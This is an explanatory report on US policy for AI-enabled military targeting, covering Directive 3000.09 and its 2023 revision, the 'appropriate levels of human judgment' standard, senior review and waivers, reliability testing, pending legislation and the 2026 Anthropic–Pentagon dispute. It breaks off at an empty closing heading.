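# US government policy on reliability and human judgment in AI-enabled targeting

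## The policy documents and the weapons they cover

The United States governs the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in military targeting mainly through executive policy. Targeting includes both choosing what to attack and attacking it. AI can be used in a weapon that finds and strikes targets after launch, or in software that suggests targets to people who then decide. Most of the policy is in three documents. They differ considerably in how binding they are, and only one has detailed rules for particular kinds of weapon.

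The oldest is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which most people cite by its number, Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed it on 21 November 2012. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved a rewritten text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023. President Trump ordered another update on 5 June 2026, as Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) noted in a worried letter to the defense secretary, but in August the official list of directives, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2023 version. (The Department of War is the same department. An executive order of September 2025 gave it that second name.)

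A directive of this sort is an internal order that binds every part of the department, from the secretary's office to the combatant commands that run operations, and nobody outside it. The text contains no penalty for a breach, so enforcement is up to the chain of command, and the department can rewrite the rules itself. The law of war binds US forces whatever the directive contains.

On 21 February 2020 the secretary of defense issued a memorandum adopting five ethical principles for AI, which the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had recommended in October 2019. AI is to be *responsible* (people use judgment and care, and stay answerable for it), *equitable* (the department works to reduce unintended bias), *traceable* (staff understand the technology and can audit it), *reliable* (it has defined uses and is tested within them) and *governable* (people can switch it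 off if it behaves in unintended ways). The principles bind the department's own staff and apply more widely than the directive. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* reports that Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that any system using AI has to follow them, weapon or not. They are also so general that a breach would be hard to prove. They gained some force for weapons in 2023, when the revised directive made consistency with them a condition of senior approval.

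The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a statement between governments that covers weapons and many other military uses of AI. The State Department issued it on 9 November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by late November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Because the declaration is not a treaty, a state that disregards it breaks no law by doing so and faces no tribunal, though the other endorsers can try to embarrass it.

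### Which weapons count as autonomous

The directive's categories depend on who picks the target, not on how sophisticated the software is. An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further action by an operator. If the operator can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, the weapon is an *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system*, which is still a kind of autonomous weapon. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is meant to engage only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software can find and track possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, as long as a person decides what to hit. The Congressional Research Service describes the human as "out of the loop" for full autonomy, "on the loop"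 for supervised weapons and "in the loop" for semi-autonomous ones, using the popular phrases.

The meaning of "specific target group" therefore matters, but the 2012 text left it undefined. Since 2023 it has meant a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than tanks in general or all tanks of one model. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Paul Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, called this the most significant clarification in the new version.

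The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms such as surveillance drones, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (with a laser or a wire, for instance), mines or unexploded ordnance. The 2023 text also excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which matters for software that recommends targets but does not fire weapons. Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase either, which Breaking Defense described as lab work, pre-prototypes and field experiments.

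The Phalanx gun, which defends a warship against incoming missiles, shows how the definitions apply to a real weapon. In its automatic mode it is autonomous, because no operator picks the missile it shoots at, and operator-supervised, because sailors can halt it. The US military had autonomous weapons in service long before it had a directive about them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* recorded that Hicks named Phalanx and the Navy's Aegis destroyers when she spoke of autonomous weapons that the department had worked with "for decades".

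A homing missile that locks on after launch switches on its seeker in flight and locks on to what the seeker finds. The directive still classes it as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that the only targets within the seeker's reach are ones an operator chose. The classification therefore depends on how the missile is used, not on its hardware alone. If a crew fired the same missile into an area without first choosing a target, hoping it would find one, the missile would be selecting its own target.

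A munition that searches an area for a type of target, such as any radar of a given kind, is autonomous because a type of target is not a specific target group. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to hunt radar emitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's own definition. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator must approve each strike. The article's example is Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission alone but is reportedly used with a person making the final call. In a hypothetical case from the same article, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The definitions do not settle whether the separate tanks are still the group that the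 commander selected.

The policy forbids none of these categories. The Congressional Research Service explicitly corrects frequent news reports that US policy bans autonomous weapons, and Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. The directive also does not require a person to approve every attack. The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it, although a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026 cited it for the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than approval of each attack, and it contains a procedure for approving weapons that attack without such approval.

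### The senior review

In the senior review, three top Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before fielding, unless the weapon is exempt. In a major program, formal development starts at "Milestone B", when a design leaves the technology maturation stage. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, and it includes prototypes that troops will use in operations.

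A program office first has to work out whether its weapon needs the review at all, and the 2023 text includes a flow chart for the purpose. No review is necessary if an earlier approval already covers the weapon, or if the weapon is only ever meant to work semi-autonomously. Three sorts of autonomous weapon are exempt as well:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers, so long as the weapon fires only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
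- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic attack.

Phalanx on a crewed ship fits the first of these exemptions, but a munition like Harpy fits none and would need the review. An exempt weapon still has to meet the directive's requirements on human judgment and testing and go through ordinary acquisition approval. Since 2023, the department's acquisition guidance has also had to require program offices to document why a weapon is exempt.

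If no exemption applies, the office sends its request to the under secretary of defense for policy. A working group from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff helps prepare the case but does not decide it. The officials who decide must check different things at each stage.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
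| Human judgment | The design leaves room for it | Demonstrated with the system's interfaces, training and doctrine |
| Failures and testing | The design minimizes failures; test plans exist | Tests have assessed the system in realistic conditions; monitoring is in place |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

At the earlier stage, the officials also verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that its design and the plan for its use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. If the review does not end in approval, the flow chart leads to an instruction not to develop or field the system.

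The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and any one of the four reviewing officials may request the waiver. The 2012 version joined its three officials with an "and", which suggests that they had to ask together. It also barred waivers of the legal review, a protection that the 2023 text drops. This change may matter less than it appears to, because a separate paragraph that the waiver does not cover still requires the military departments to carry out legal reviews of these weapons. The waiver does not cover the testing rules either.

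### What changed in 2023

Officials presented the new text as a clarification. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" and pointed out that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own news story, also described the core as unchanged. That is a fair description of the core, because the definition of an autonomous weapon, the standard of human judgment and the two rounds of approval all survived.

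Many of the edits answer practical questions that the 2012 text left open. According to Scharre, it had been unclear where a program office should go to start a review or ask whether it needed one, and nothing in the acquisition process required anyone to consider the question. The change in reviewing officials was mostly administrative. The old acquisition under secretary's job was split in two in 2018, so a different successor now takes part in each round of review, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs has replaced the chairman as a reviewer.

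Other edits tightened the rules. An approved weapon now needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Scharre considered this addition particularly consequential. Having a semi-autonomous mode no longer exempts a weapon with an autonomous mode from review. The 2012 text required weapons to finish their attacks within the time the commander intended, and the new text adds a geographic limit.

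The exemptions from senior review, however, grew broader. In 2012 a supervised defensive weapon was exempt only if it protected a crewed base or was aboard the crewed platform it protected. The 2023 text also exempts "networked" defense, in which the weapon can be away from what it protects. Scharre observed that this removes the people who could have shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new, and it does not require that the incoming attack be fast or massive. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work" in this exemption. A robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon for its own protection, wander near enemy tanks and open fire, all without senior approval. The exemption allows it to fire only at equipment, but that would not protect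 the people inside the tanks.

The 2012 text required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not start choosing its own targets if it lost its communications link. The 2023 text dropped this safeguard, although a weapon designed to behave that way would now count as having an autonomous mode and would need the review unless an exemption applied. "Clarification" therefore describes the changes to the procedure well, but not the changes to the exemptions. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots criticized the directive, telling Breaking Defense that it is "not a policy of self-restraint".

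### Reviews and waivers on the record

Little is public about how often the senior review has taken place. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense inferred that either no program had met the conditions for review or any that did had received waivers. The first explanation is plausible because the best-known autonomous weapons in US service are defensive ones like Phalanx, which are exempt.

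Since the 2023 revision, the department has stopped answering questions about its reviews of particular weapons. In August 2023 a senior official said that the review process had started but that the details were "not unclassified". The next month a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. As of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security reads the directive to mean that the military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That reading goes beyond the text, which allows such weapons with senior approval, and any approvals are secret.

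Congress is entitled to more information than the public. The defense act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The 2025 act added a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the 2026 act now also requires the secretary to send the committees a written notice within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason for it, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The same duty applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* is an unofficial copy of the text in an online collection of AI laws. Section 1061 does not let Congress block a waiver, and the notice may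 arrive after the weapon is in use.

Only the directive requires the review, so the department could abolish it and inform Congress afterwards. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense act for fiscal year 2027 that would write the review into law. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) described the Senate text's final passage as uncertain.

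## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The central rule of Directive 3000.09, unchanged since 2012, is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define the phrase. The main official explanation is in an August 2018 US government paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Those talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The Congressional Research Service quotes the paper and adds its own interpretation.

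### The words of the standard

The 2018 paper calls "appropriate" "a flexible term" and says there is not "a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the domain (such as land, sea or air), the type of warfare and the circumstances of the operation.

The word "levels" is plural because the degree of human involvement can also differ between the functions of a single weapon. For example, a missile's software might do all of the steering while a person alone chooses the target. The phrase has no scale or number attached, so a program office cannot look up whether its weapon allows enough judgment.

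The Congressional Research Service takes "judgment" to mean broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not mean manual control, although press reports often treat the two as the same. Someone has to determine that the use is careful and that it complies with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force).

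Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic noted in their review of the 2023 directive that the United States has repeatedly objected to the word "control" in international meetings. The revised directive also deleted the word in several places. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment, and that the text was "cleaner" without it. The deletion quoted in the review reveals little about the operator's role, because the deleted phrase, "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", refers to hijacking. The glossary still lists enemy cyber attacks as a cause of failure.

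The phrase "over the use of force" is broad and does not require judgment over each shot, or even each target. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the yearly defense authorization acts, cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who says a person must assess the operational environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then work autonomously.

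### When a person can exercise judgment

People can exercise judgment over the use of a weapon at four main points. During *design*, engineers and officials decide what kinds of object the software will treat as targets and what limits a crew can set. At *authorization*, a commander decides whether the weapon suits the mission. At *launch*, an operator considers what is known about the area at that moment and activates the weapon. During *supervision*, which requires a working link to the weapon, an operator watches the attack and can stop it.

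The standard does not require judgment at all four points. For an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises, the last human decision may be the launch, and the attack then depends on whether the facts known at launch still hold. As a partial safeguard, the directive requires a weapon to break off or get more input from the operator if it cannot finish its attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. This helps only if the weapon can detect that it is outside those limits.

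Two further rules are meant to ensure that the judgment is informed. The weapon's interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators". Training, tactics and doctrine must be available and up to date, and commanders and operators must use them to learn what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. A commander who does not know that a munition confuses civilian radars with military ones has not really judged the risk of launching it. Neither rule sets a minimum time for thought, which matters when people hurriedly approve what software recommends.

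The department's "responsible" principle of 2020 uses similar wording, requiring personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. Unlike the directive's rule, which concerns what a weapon's design allows, the principle concerns how people behave. It also leaves "appropriate" undefined, as the directive does.

### The case for a flexible standard

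The US government's argument rests on two premises, the first of which is that the right degree of human involvement varies with the weapon and the setting. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a salvo of missiles and could lose the ship if someone had to approve each shot, while planners of a strike on a building may have days. A weapon that needs constant supervision may not work at all where an enemy jams radio signals, and the Congressional Research Service gives operations in such places as a reason for wanting autonomous weapons. Any single level of involvement would be too strict for some of these cases or too lax for others.

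Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic object that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is or who decides. The phrase does not rule out any weapon if it can be interpreted to fit all of them.

A defender of the directive can reply that the standard, on any reading, excludes a weapon that launches itself at targets nobody has considered, because no person would have decided how, when, where or why to use it. Before a weapon that goes through senior review can be fielded, identifiable officials must also be satisfied that it allows appropriate levels of human judgment.

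This reply shows that the standard has a minimum, but a low one. The government's premise that the right level varies justifies having several levels, but not leaving them all unstated. The department could publish what it expects for different types of weapons, such as ship defenses and long-range munitions. Outsiders also cannot infer its expectations from past decisions, because it does not discuss its reviews of particular weapons.

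The government's other premise is that manual control can make an attack less accurate. In a March 2018 paper on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies, which the Congressional Research Service also quotes, it argued that automated functions can help weapons hit military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". These functions include identifying, selecting and tracking targets. If the government is right, requiring manual control could lead to the deaths of civilians whom a more automated weapon would have spared.

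For Human Rights Watch and the clinic, however, control covers "both the mental judgment and the physical act" needed to keep the system from posing moral, legal and other threats. They prefer the standard of *meaningful human control* and want states to prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without it. They would also prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people. Both prohibitions would apply however accurate the weapon was. The 2023 directive says that minimizing failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". The review responds that never engaging might be the right policy for the weapons it wants prohibited.

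Such a ban would apply even where the weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, and the extra mistakes would harm civilians. That is a serious objection if the weapon really is better. But the accuracy premise is strongest for guidance, and a semi-autonomous missile already has automated guidance after a person chooses its target. The case for letting the weapon choose depends on a further claim, that its software picks lawful targets at least as well as people would in the same conditions. The quoted passage offers no measurement of this, only the claim that automation "can" do better. The premise is therefore a good argument against requiring manual steering, which the campaigners are not asking for, but it does much less to show who should select the target.

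The disagreement has also affected diplomacy. By early 2023, more than 70 countries thought a new treaty with prohibitions and restrictions was necessary, according to Human Rights Watch and the clinic. The United States opposed negotiating new law and argued for voluntary commitments, but its 2021 proposal for a shared code of conduct won little support.

### Both standards applied to a munition that searches for targets

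Suppose a commander wants to destroy air-defense radars in a desert and has a radar-hunting munition like Harpy. That morning's intelligence shows three military radars there and no civilian ones. The commander limits the search to twenty square kilometers and thirty minutes, and a trained operator launches the munition. This use probably meets the US standard if the weapon has passed senior review. People have judged the type of target, the place, the time and the legality of the attack, although nobody has chosen which radar the munition will hit.

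Now suppose the search lasts six hours and covers a busy port, where civilian ships use radar too. The operator's information from launch may be of little use by the fifth hour. A careful commander would refuse to launch, and the law of war might require this. But the directive sets no maximum time or area. It requires the weapon to stay within the limits the commander intended, and those limits may allow a six-hour search.

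"Meaningful" seems to need about as much interpretation as "appropriate", because the result under meaningful human control depends on what counts as control. If a person has to approve each target, the munition fails both in the desert and at the port, although the rule would protect few civilians in the desert. If limits on time, area and target type can be enough, the munition passes in the desert and fails at the port, and a careful commander would reach the same results under the US standard. The campaigners' mention of a physical act suggests that someone should be able to intervene, which would count against a munition that is out of radio contact.

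The two approaches differ much more clearly if the munition targets soldiers instead of radars. Human Rights Watch and the clinic would ban it, no matter how small the area or how good the intelligence. The directive would permit it with senior approval, or with a waiver of the review in an urgent case. This difference comes from the separate ban on targeting people, which a state could adopt without deciding what "meaningful" means.

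### The attempts to write the standard into law

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, proposed a different phrase, "ultimate human responsibility", in a bill he introduced on 4 June 2026, the day before the president ordered an update of the directive. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* defines the phrase as the ability of a commander or operator to exercise "informed human agency". That person must be able to understand the context in which the weapon is operating, to supervise the use of force and intervene in it or end it, and to ensure that it complies with the law and the rules of engagement.

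The bill would cover any "artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, buys or operates, as well as autonomous weapons, so it could reach software that only recommends targets. It would also add several duties to those in the directive:

- Systems would have to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, so that investigators could review an attack afterwards.
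- The director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's office for realistic weapons tests, would have to certify any weapon able to select and engage targets without human supervision. Nobody could field it without that certificate, which would depend partly on an independent team's attempts to trick or disrupt it.
- A central repository would collect failures and near misses. It would include cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent but nobody attacked.
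- Operators would take regular tests in identifying targets by hand, and could report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal.

The bill does not require that a human always be able to stop the weapon. Its duties to allow supervision, intervention and a switch to manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design", and all of its design duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". A manufacturer could build a munition without a radio link and argue that its design makes intervention inappropriate. The rule would then depend on the design it is supposed to constrain. The certification and records requirements would be harder to avoid and are probably the bill's more important additions.

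Much of Kelly's language went into the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. The draft mainly follows a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to Liang, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It keeps both "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility". The directive requires a design that *allows* judgment, while the draft would require the department to ensure that personnel *exercise* it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a related ban on applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That would turn a design rule into a legal limit on attacks, but its strictness would still depend on what "appropriate" means.

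The draft is meant to make the phrase more specific. Liang lists supervision by operators, ways to intervene or stop an attack, fail-safes that enable manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of target selection. The committee also included an incident repository like Kelly's. Its text would write the senior review into law and prohibit using AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, suggest that Kelly's provision would effectively override the president's order to update the directive. The provision would at least keep the department from dropping the standard on its own authority, though it would not require a person to approve each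 strike.

The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the draft to the full Senate. Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the war with Iran. On 14 July a motion to open debate failed with 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on 22 July. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that House leaders planned to attach it to a disputed voter identification bill before sending it to the Senate. The House committee had wanted to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put AI safeguards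 in the act. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026, so the directive remains the source of the standard.

### The American and Chinese leaders' reported agreement

On 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what sounded like a stricter rule. Just back from President Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

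Bessent's version is broader than the directive in one respect, because "military decisions" could include intelligence, cyber operations and the choice of targets by software, as well as the use of weapons. It may also be stricter, depending on which decisions count. If each choice of a target is a military decision, a person must take part in every one, and using the munition over the desert would break the agreement. If only the decision to launch counts, using the munition complies, as it probably does under the directive. But "involved" is weaker than "judgment", because a person can be involved in a decision without understanding it.

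Other accounts of the agreement are narrower. The headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) refers only to "major military strikes" and adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, so there is no exact wording to settle the question.

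## How reliability is tested, and who decides what is reliable enough

A commander needs a fair idea of how a weapon will behave in order to judge whether to launch it. Directive 3000.09 therefore combines its rule on human judgment with testing rules for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

### What the tests have to show

Verification establishes whether engineers built a system to its specification, and validation whether the system suits its purpose. Developmental testing takes place while the design can still change. In operational testing, troops use the system in conditions close to combat. The Department of Defense wants this work to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon:

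- functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures;
- stays within the commander's intended limits of time and area, or else stops or asks the operator;
- is robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures.

Testing against the same few decoys every time would hardly satisfy the first requirement, because a real enemy changes tactics after seeing the weapon work. To check that the weapon stops when required, testers have to push it past its limits, for instance by delaying it or jamming its navigation. A munition out of radio contact cannot receive input from an operator, so it has to break off the attack.

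The directive defines "failure" broadly to include human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so a weapon that attacks a decoy has failed even if its code ran correctly.

The directive has several general rules for testing weapons that use AI, although NOTUS reported that it does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. Testers must confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements" and that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. For all the weapons it covers, the directive also requires an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed.

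Two of the department's 2020 principles add to these rules. Under the "reliable" principle, AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and its safety, security and effectiveness are subject to "testing and assurance within those defined uses across their entire life cycles". Good test results over a desert would therefore not justify using a radar-hunting munition near a port. The "governable" principle requires the department to design AI that fulfills its intended functions and can notice and prevent effects that nobody intended. There must also be a way to disengage a fielded system, or switch it off, if it starts to misbehave. The principle does not specify whether a person or the software deactivates the system. The Defense Innovation Board's 2019 draft had explicitly allowed either.

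### Testing again after a change

Testing continues after the first operational trials. The program collects data from the system, and testers check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. They also look for new "operating states", such as a search mode that an update adds to a munition, and each new state needs its own tests. A change in how the weapon moves from one state to another may require another operational test of the whole system. The director of operational test and evaluation decides how much of this testing is necessary. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the environment that require more testing.

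These rules are hard to apply to machine learning. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out that small changes to a dataset or training process can significantly shift a model's behavior in ways that are hard to trace. Testing a model can also take longer than building the next version. Commanders may then have to choose between a tested model trained on old data and a newer one that nobody has fully tested. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that review runs alongside development. That could catch defects earlier, but it would not reduce the number of trials needed to measure a low error rate.

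### Whether any document sets a maximum error rate

The directive, the 2020 principles and the 2023 declaration give no maximum error rate. The directive's glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it does not define "acceptable".

The drafters expected more precise standards. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". But this duty appears among research priorities and has no deadline. Individual programs can set their own numerical requirements, which the public may never see.

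In practice, several officials decide what is reliable enough. The service that wants the weapon runs the tests, and the research under secretary evaluates the developmental tests. The director of operational test and evaluation judges the results for programs under that office's oversight, including the largest. Weapons that need the senior review must also satisfy the reviewing officials. A small defensive weapon that is exempt from the review and outside the director's oversight gets much less independent scrutiny.

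A fixed numerical limit would make it harder to lower the standard under pressure. As a deadline approaches, officials can accept weaker evidence as giving "sufficient confidence". If the limit were published, a program's failure to meet it would be visible. Congress could also use the limits to compare weapons, and manufacturers would know in advance what they had to prove.

The main objection to a single reliability threshold is that errors differ in their consequences. The directive ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that could hit a crowded street needs stronger test evidence than one that jams an enemy drone. A ship's crew under missile attack might also reasonably accept an error rate that would be intolerable in a city.

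The number would also depend on what testers count. Suppose a munition wrongly attacks one in a hundred civilian radars it encounters. It would make no such errors over a desert with no civilian radars, but could be expected to make two near a port with 200.

The department has tried a fixed limit for another type of weapon, cluster munitions. In 2008 it decided that after 2018 it would use only those that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. In 2017 it dropped the deadline because it did not have enough replacements. A numerical limit in a policy can therefore be abandoned, but in this case the department had to abandon its commitment openly.

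These objections apply to a single numerical limit for all weapons. They are weaker against separate limits for each class of weapon, with the test conditions stated. The thresholds that the directive already calls for could be set this way.

### What a number would demand

Suppose the department required 95% confidence that a weapon errs in fewer than 1% of cases. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of getting through one trial without an error would be 0.99, and the chance of getting through *n* independent trials would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers need enough trials to make such a lucky run unlikely, with a probability of no more than 5%:

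0.99^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.07

To meet an error limit of 1%, the weapon needs 299 trials without an error. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Dividing three by the error limit gives the approximate number of error-free trials needed. If one error occurs in the 1% test, the weapon needs 473 trials in total.

Few programs could afford to fire hundreds of missiles for this purpose. At the same confidence, twenty live shots without an error would rule out only error rates above about 14%. Most trials would have to be simulations, which help only to the extent that they resemble real conditions. If a software update changes the weapon's behavior, the earlier trials provide little evidence of how reliable it is now.

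Even 299 trials without a failure may not predict how a weapon will perform in battle. Estimating its reliability from those trials assumes that they are independent and cover the same mix of situations the weapon will meet in use. Three hundred runs past the same parked trucks in the same weather are closer to one repeated trial than to 300 independent ones. An enemy also looks for situations in which the weapon fails and creates more of them, so the error rate can rise even if the software hasn't changed.

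Reliability also depends on the setting. Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger who argues against autonomous weapons in close ground combat, observes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that AI performs well where conditions are structured, repeatable and rich in data. The sky is fairly close to that, unlike a ruined street, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A test range can include some of these cases, but only those its designers have thought of.

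People make such mistakes too. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorized his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same place, but it was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the information might have helped, as long as a person still made the decision. A weapon that errs in 1% of cases could be safer than soldiers in the same position, but the department would have to measure the soldiers' error rate to know.

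### The cuts to the testing office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's main independent check on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office did redundant work that was not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

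Halving this office left fewer people who can challenge a military service's test plan or its reading of the results. It did not halve the amount of testing, because the services run most tests themselves. Under the directive, the office also develops test standards for autonomous weapons and decides how much retesting an update needs. The quality of these judgments matters more because there is no numerical limit.

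### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, which already supplied its AI model Claude to the Pentagon, openly disagreed with the department about whether the model was reliable enough. On 9 January Hegseth ordered that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States.

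The company's argument on weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and would put troops and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defense and offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable.

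The Pentagon answered that the elected government and its military commanders, not a contractor, must decide how to use lawful tools. A commander who depends on a system needs to know that its supplier will not withdraw it in the middle of an operation. Voters also cannot remove a company's chief executive. But this argument concerns authority and does not address Amodei's technical claim. Anthropic knows a great deal about how its model fails, though far less than the department about the missions.

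The testing rules still bind the department under an "any lawful use" clause. But the directive that contains them is policy rather than law, so a use that breaks it could still be lawful. A vendor that accepts the clause has to trust the department to keep its testing rules and follow them. If the department had published a reliability threshold, the two sides could at least have tested Claude against it.

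The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts its role in defense work. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. These rulings concerned security and free speech, so they did not settle whether the models were reliable enough for weapons.

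### NSPM-11 and the overdue revision

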